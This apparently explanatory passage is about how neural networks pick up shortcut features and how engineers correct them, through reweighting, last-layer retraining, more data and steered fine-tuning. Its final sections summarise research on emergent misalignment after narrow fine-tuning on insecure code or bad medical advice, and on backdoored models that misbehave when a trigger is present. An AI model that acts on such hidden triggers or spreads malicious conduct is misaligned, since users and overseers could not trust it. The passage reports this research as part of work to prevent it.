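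Hu and colleagues then tried the method on a model with a billion weights. When trained on brackets first, the model reached the same loss as ordinary training on about 1.6 billion tokens did, but used 33% fewer tokens in total. They also found that parts of the network that formed during the bracket stage remained important for grammar after the model had learned English. This supports Goodale's view that practice builds reusable mechanisms.

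*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a small model on two simple exercises with sets improved its performance on both natural language and computer code, but training on sorting helped only with natural language. A small amount of training on these exercises was enough to help, and more wasn't clearly better.

The strongest challenge comes from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which distinguishes between adding artificial data to a fixed amount of text and dividing a fixed amount of computation between the two. Adding artificial data can help when there is little text, but the benefit shrinks as the amount of text grows. When computation is fixed, training on artificial strings leaves less computation for text, and a model that made several passes over the same 100 million tokens of text did better than a model trained with any of the artificial curricula.

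This conflicts with Hu's finding that replacing some text with brackets was an efficient use of computation. The two studies used different texts and training set-ups, so both results may be right for their own conditions. It is also unclear whether the lasting benefit is a bias towards grammar. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* still found some useful bias at small scales, while *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concludes that the benefit persists in larger models but is not grammatical.

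### Changing the data or the objective

Engineers who know which feature misleads a network can often make that feature less useful in training, without changing the network itself. Geirhos and colleagues did this with their repainted photographs, but they had to know that texture was the problem, and the correction didn't help with blur. The newer training methods that shift networks towards shape don't require repainted textures, but their designers were still guided by human vision or language.

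Another approach is to change the training objective. Suppose a training set has 490 white swans, 490 brown bears, 10 black swans and 10 polar bears. A rule based on colour misclassifies only the last two groups, so its average error is 2%. A rule based on shape might misclassify 5% of each group, so its average error is 5%, and ordinary training favours colour. If the engineers weight the four groups equally, the colour rule's error rises to 50% while the shape rule's stays at 5%, so training favours shape. Training on the error of the group with the highest error also favours shape, since that error is 100% for colour and 5% for shape. Both changes sacrifice some average accuracy, because the shape rule makes more mistakes on the common animals.

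The method can fail with large networks, which can use colour and memorize the 20 exceptions. Every group then has a training loss close to zero, so changing how much each group counts makes little difference. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported this problem in 2019 and found that training for the worst-served group worked well only when they also stopped training early or penalized large weights more heavily than usual. With these precautions, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

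A simpler remedy is to discard data until the groups are the same size. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that simple balancing did about as well as more elaborate methods. In the example, though, this would discard 960 of the 1,000 pictures.

All these methods need someone to identify colour as the problem and label each picture by group. A method from 2021 called Just Train Twice partly avoids this. It trains a network briefly, finds the training pictures that the network gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Those pictures would include many of the polar bears and black swans, but also any mislabelled pictures. Just Train Twice still used group labels on held-out data to choose the settings.

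Reweighting cannot help when a group has no examples, and DeGrave's first set of chest X-rays contained no positive images from the NIH. Zech's team had both sick and healthy patients from each of their two institutions. Making pneumonia equally common in the two improved the network's results in Indiana, a hospital system that was not in its training data. But the network did worse on new patients from the original institutions, because it could no longer use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

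### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers have computed. Suppose one feature is +1 for a white animal and −1 for a dark one, and another is +1 for the shape of a swan and −1 for the shape of a bear. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "swan" if the total is positive. If the weights are 3 for colour and 1 for shape, a polar bear scores 3 − 1 = 2, and the network classifies it as a swan. With weights of 0.5 and 2, the same bear scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the network no longer makes this mistake, even though the earlier layers haven't changed.

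To correct a network by last-layer retraining, engineers train the whole network as usual, then freeze all but the last layer and retrain that layer on a separate dataset in which all groups are the same size. This dataset can be small because the last layer has relatively few weights.

According to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), retraining only a network's last layer became the leading approach to subpopulation shifts in a variety of settings. The paper combines this approach with a way of weighting individual training cases. Calculating how changing each case's weight affects the trained network would normally take a great deal of computation, but it becomes manageable when only the last layer can change.

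The success of last-layer retraining implies that the original networks had already learned the neglected features well enough for a new last layer to use them. In these cases, the bias had more effect on which features the networks used than on which they computed. In Shah's experiments, shuffling the complex features didn't change the networks' answers, which shows that the networks didn't use those features. But they may still have computed them and given them almost no weight.

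Networks may not always learn the neglected feature. If the training set includes a few polar bears, training puts some pressure on a network to learn about shape, but that pressure would be much weaker if every white animal were a swan. A pretrained network might still detect shapes because of its earlier data, while a network that started from random weights might not. Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers don't compute.

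The method also requires a diagnosis, because someone has to know which features to balance in the second set of data. If that set balances colour but all its bears stand on grass, the new last layer may rely on the grass.

### Data as a substitute for built-in bias

More data can make some built-in biases unnecessary, as in image recognition. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels and repeated patterns, whereas a vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them. The transformer still has some weaker built-in assumptions, such as treating every patch in the same way at first.

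In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million pictures, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks. The convolutional network's assumptions helped when data were scarce, but with enough data the transformer could learn what it needed. Similarly, the commuter's assumption about buses improved her estimate after ten rides but made it worse after 1,000.

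The studies of language also fit this pattern. McCoy and Griffiths's bias made little difference on the full 8.6 million words, and the benefit of artificial data in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* shrank as the amount of text grew. Many engineers have concluded that it is better to collect more data and build larger models than to design special architectures. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is an influential statement of this view.

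Hu and colleagues cite estimates that language models need 100,000 to 1 million times as much data as people to reach human-level performance. A hospital that wants to detect a rare disease can't collect 300 million examples of it. Teney and colleagues argue that architectures designed for specific kinds of data may therefore still be worthwhile.

The extra data also have to include cases that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. More X-rays from the same sources would have left DeGrave's shortcut intact. A broader collection helps because it is more likely to include a sick patient from the "healthy" hospital, or a bear on snow. Scale is therefore the only remedy here that can work without anyone knowing which coincidence in the data misleads the model, although nobody can then be sure that the new cases have removed it.

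Scale also doesn't determine what a model should learn from a small set of new examples. GPT-4o had learned from an enormous range of text before Betley's team fine-tuned it on insecure code, and it probably acquired the idea of a malicious person from that earlier text.

### Steering what a model learns from fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model on narrow examples usually want it to change in one respect and otherwise stay the same. One way to achieve this is to say so in the loss. Soligo, Turner and their colleagues did this when they trained models to give bad medical advice and nothing worse:

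total loss = loss on the medical examples + λ × change in the model's answers on other subjects

Here λ (lambda) sets how heavily training penalizes any change elsewhere. The penalty kept the misbehaviour narrow, but the researchers had to know that it might spread, and they had to supply questions from the domains they wanted to protect. The penalty does not directly control behaviour on subjects unlike those the questions cover. Since the general solution was more stable and efficient, later fine-tuning without the penalty might bring it back.

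Changing the training schedule would be more convenient because it needs no extra questions, but Zhang, Weckauff and their colleagues had little success with it.

Another option is to change what the examples imply, as the security class did in Betley's control experiment. In 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues developed a related method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Because the instruction explains the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's conduct in general.

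In a simple test, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Training instructions of this kind also reduced emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning.

A developer has to know which part of the examples is unwanted before writing the instruction. The model may also learn to misbehave when it receives a similar instruction, much as Betley's backdoored models misbehaved when their trigger was present. A test without such instructions wouldn't reveal this. The correction would then work for ordinary users but fail when people address the model differently.

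In the same year, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method that alters the model's internal activity during fine-tuning and leaves the examples unchanged. At any moment, this activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond roughly to concepts. The researchers identify a direction that represents an unwanted concept and remove the activity along it throughout fine-tuning. In two dimensions, if the activity is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept lies along the first axis, the training program replaces it with (0, 4). Training then can't lower the loss by making more use of that concept.

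On emergent misalignment, this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, and the models still did well on the narrow task. Unlike the penalty, it didn't require examples of the questions on which the model would later misbehave, but the researchers did have to recognize the unwanted concept inside the model. That is feasible for a concept like malice, which people already know to look for, but much harder for a coincidence in the training examples that nobody has noticed.
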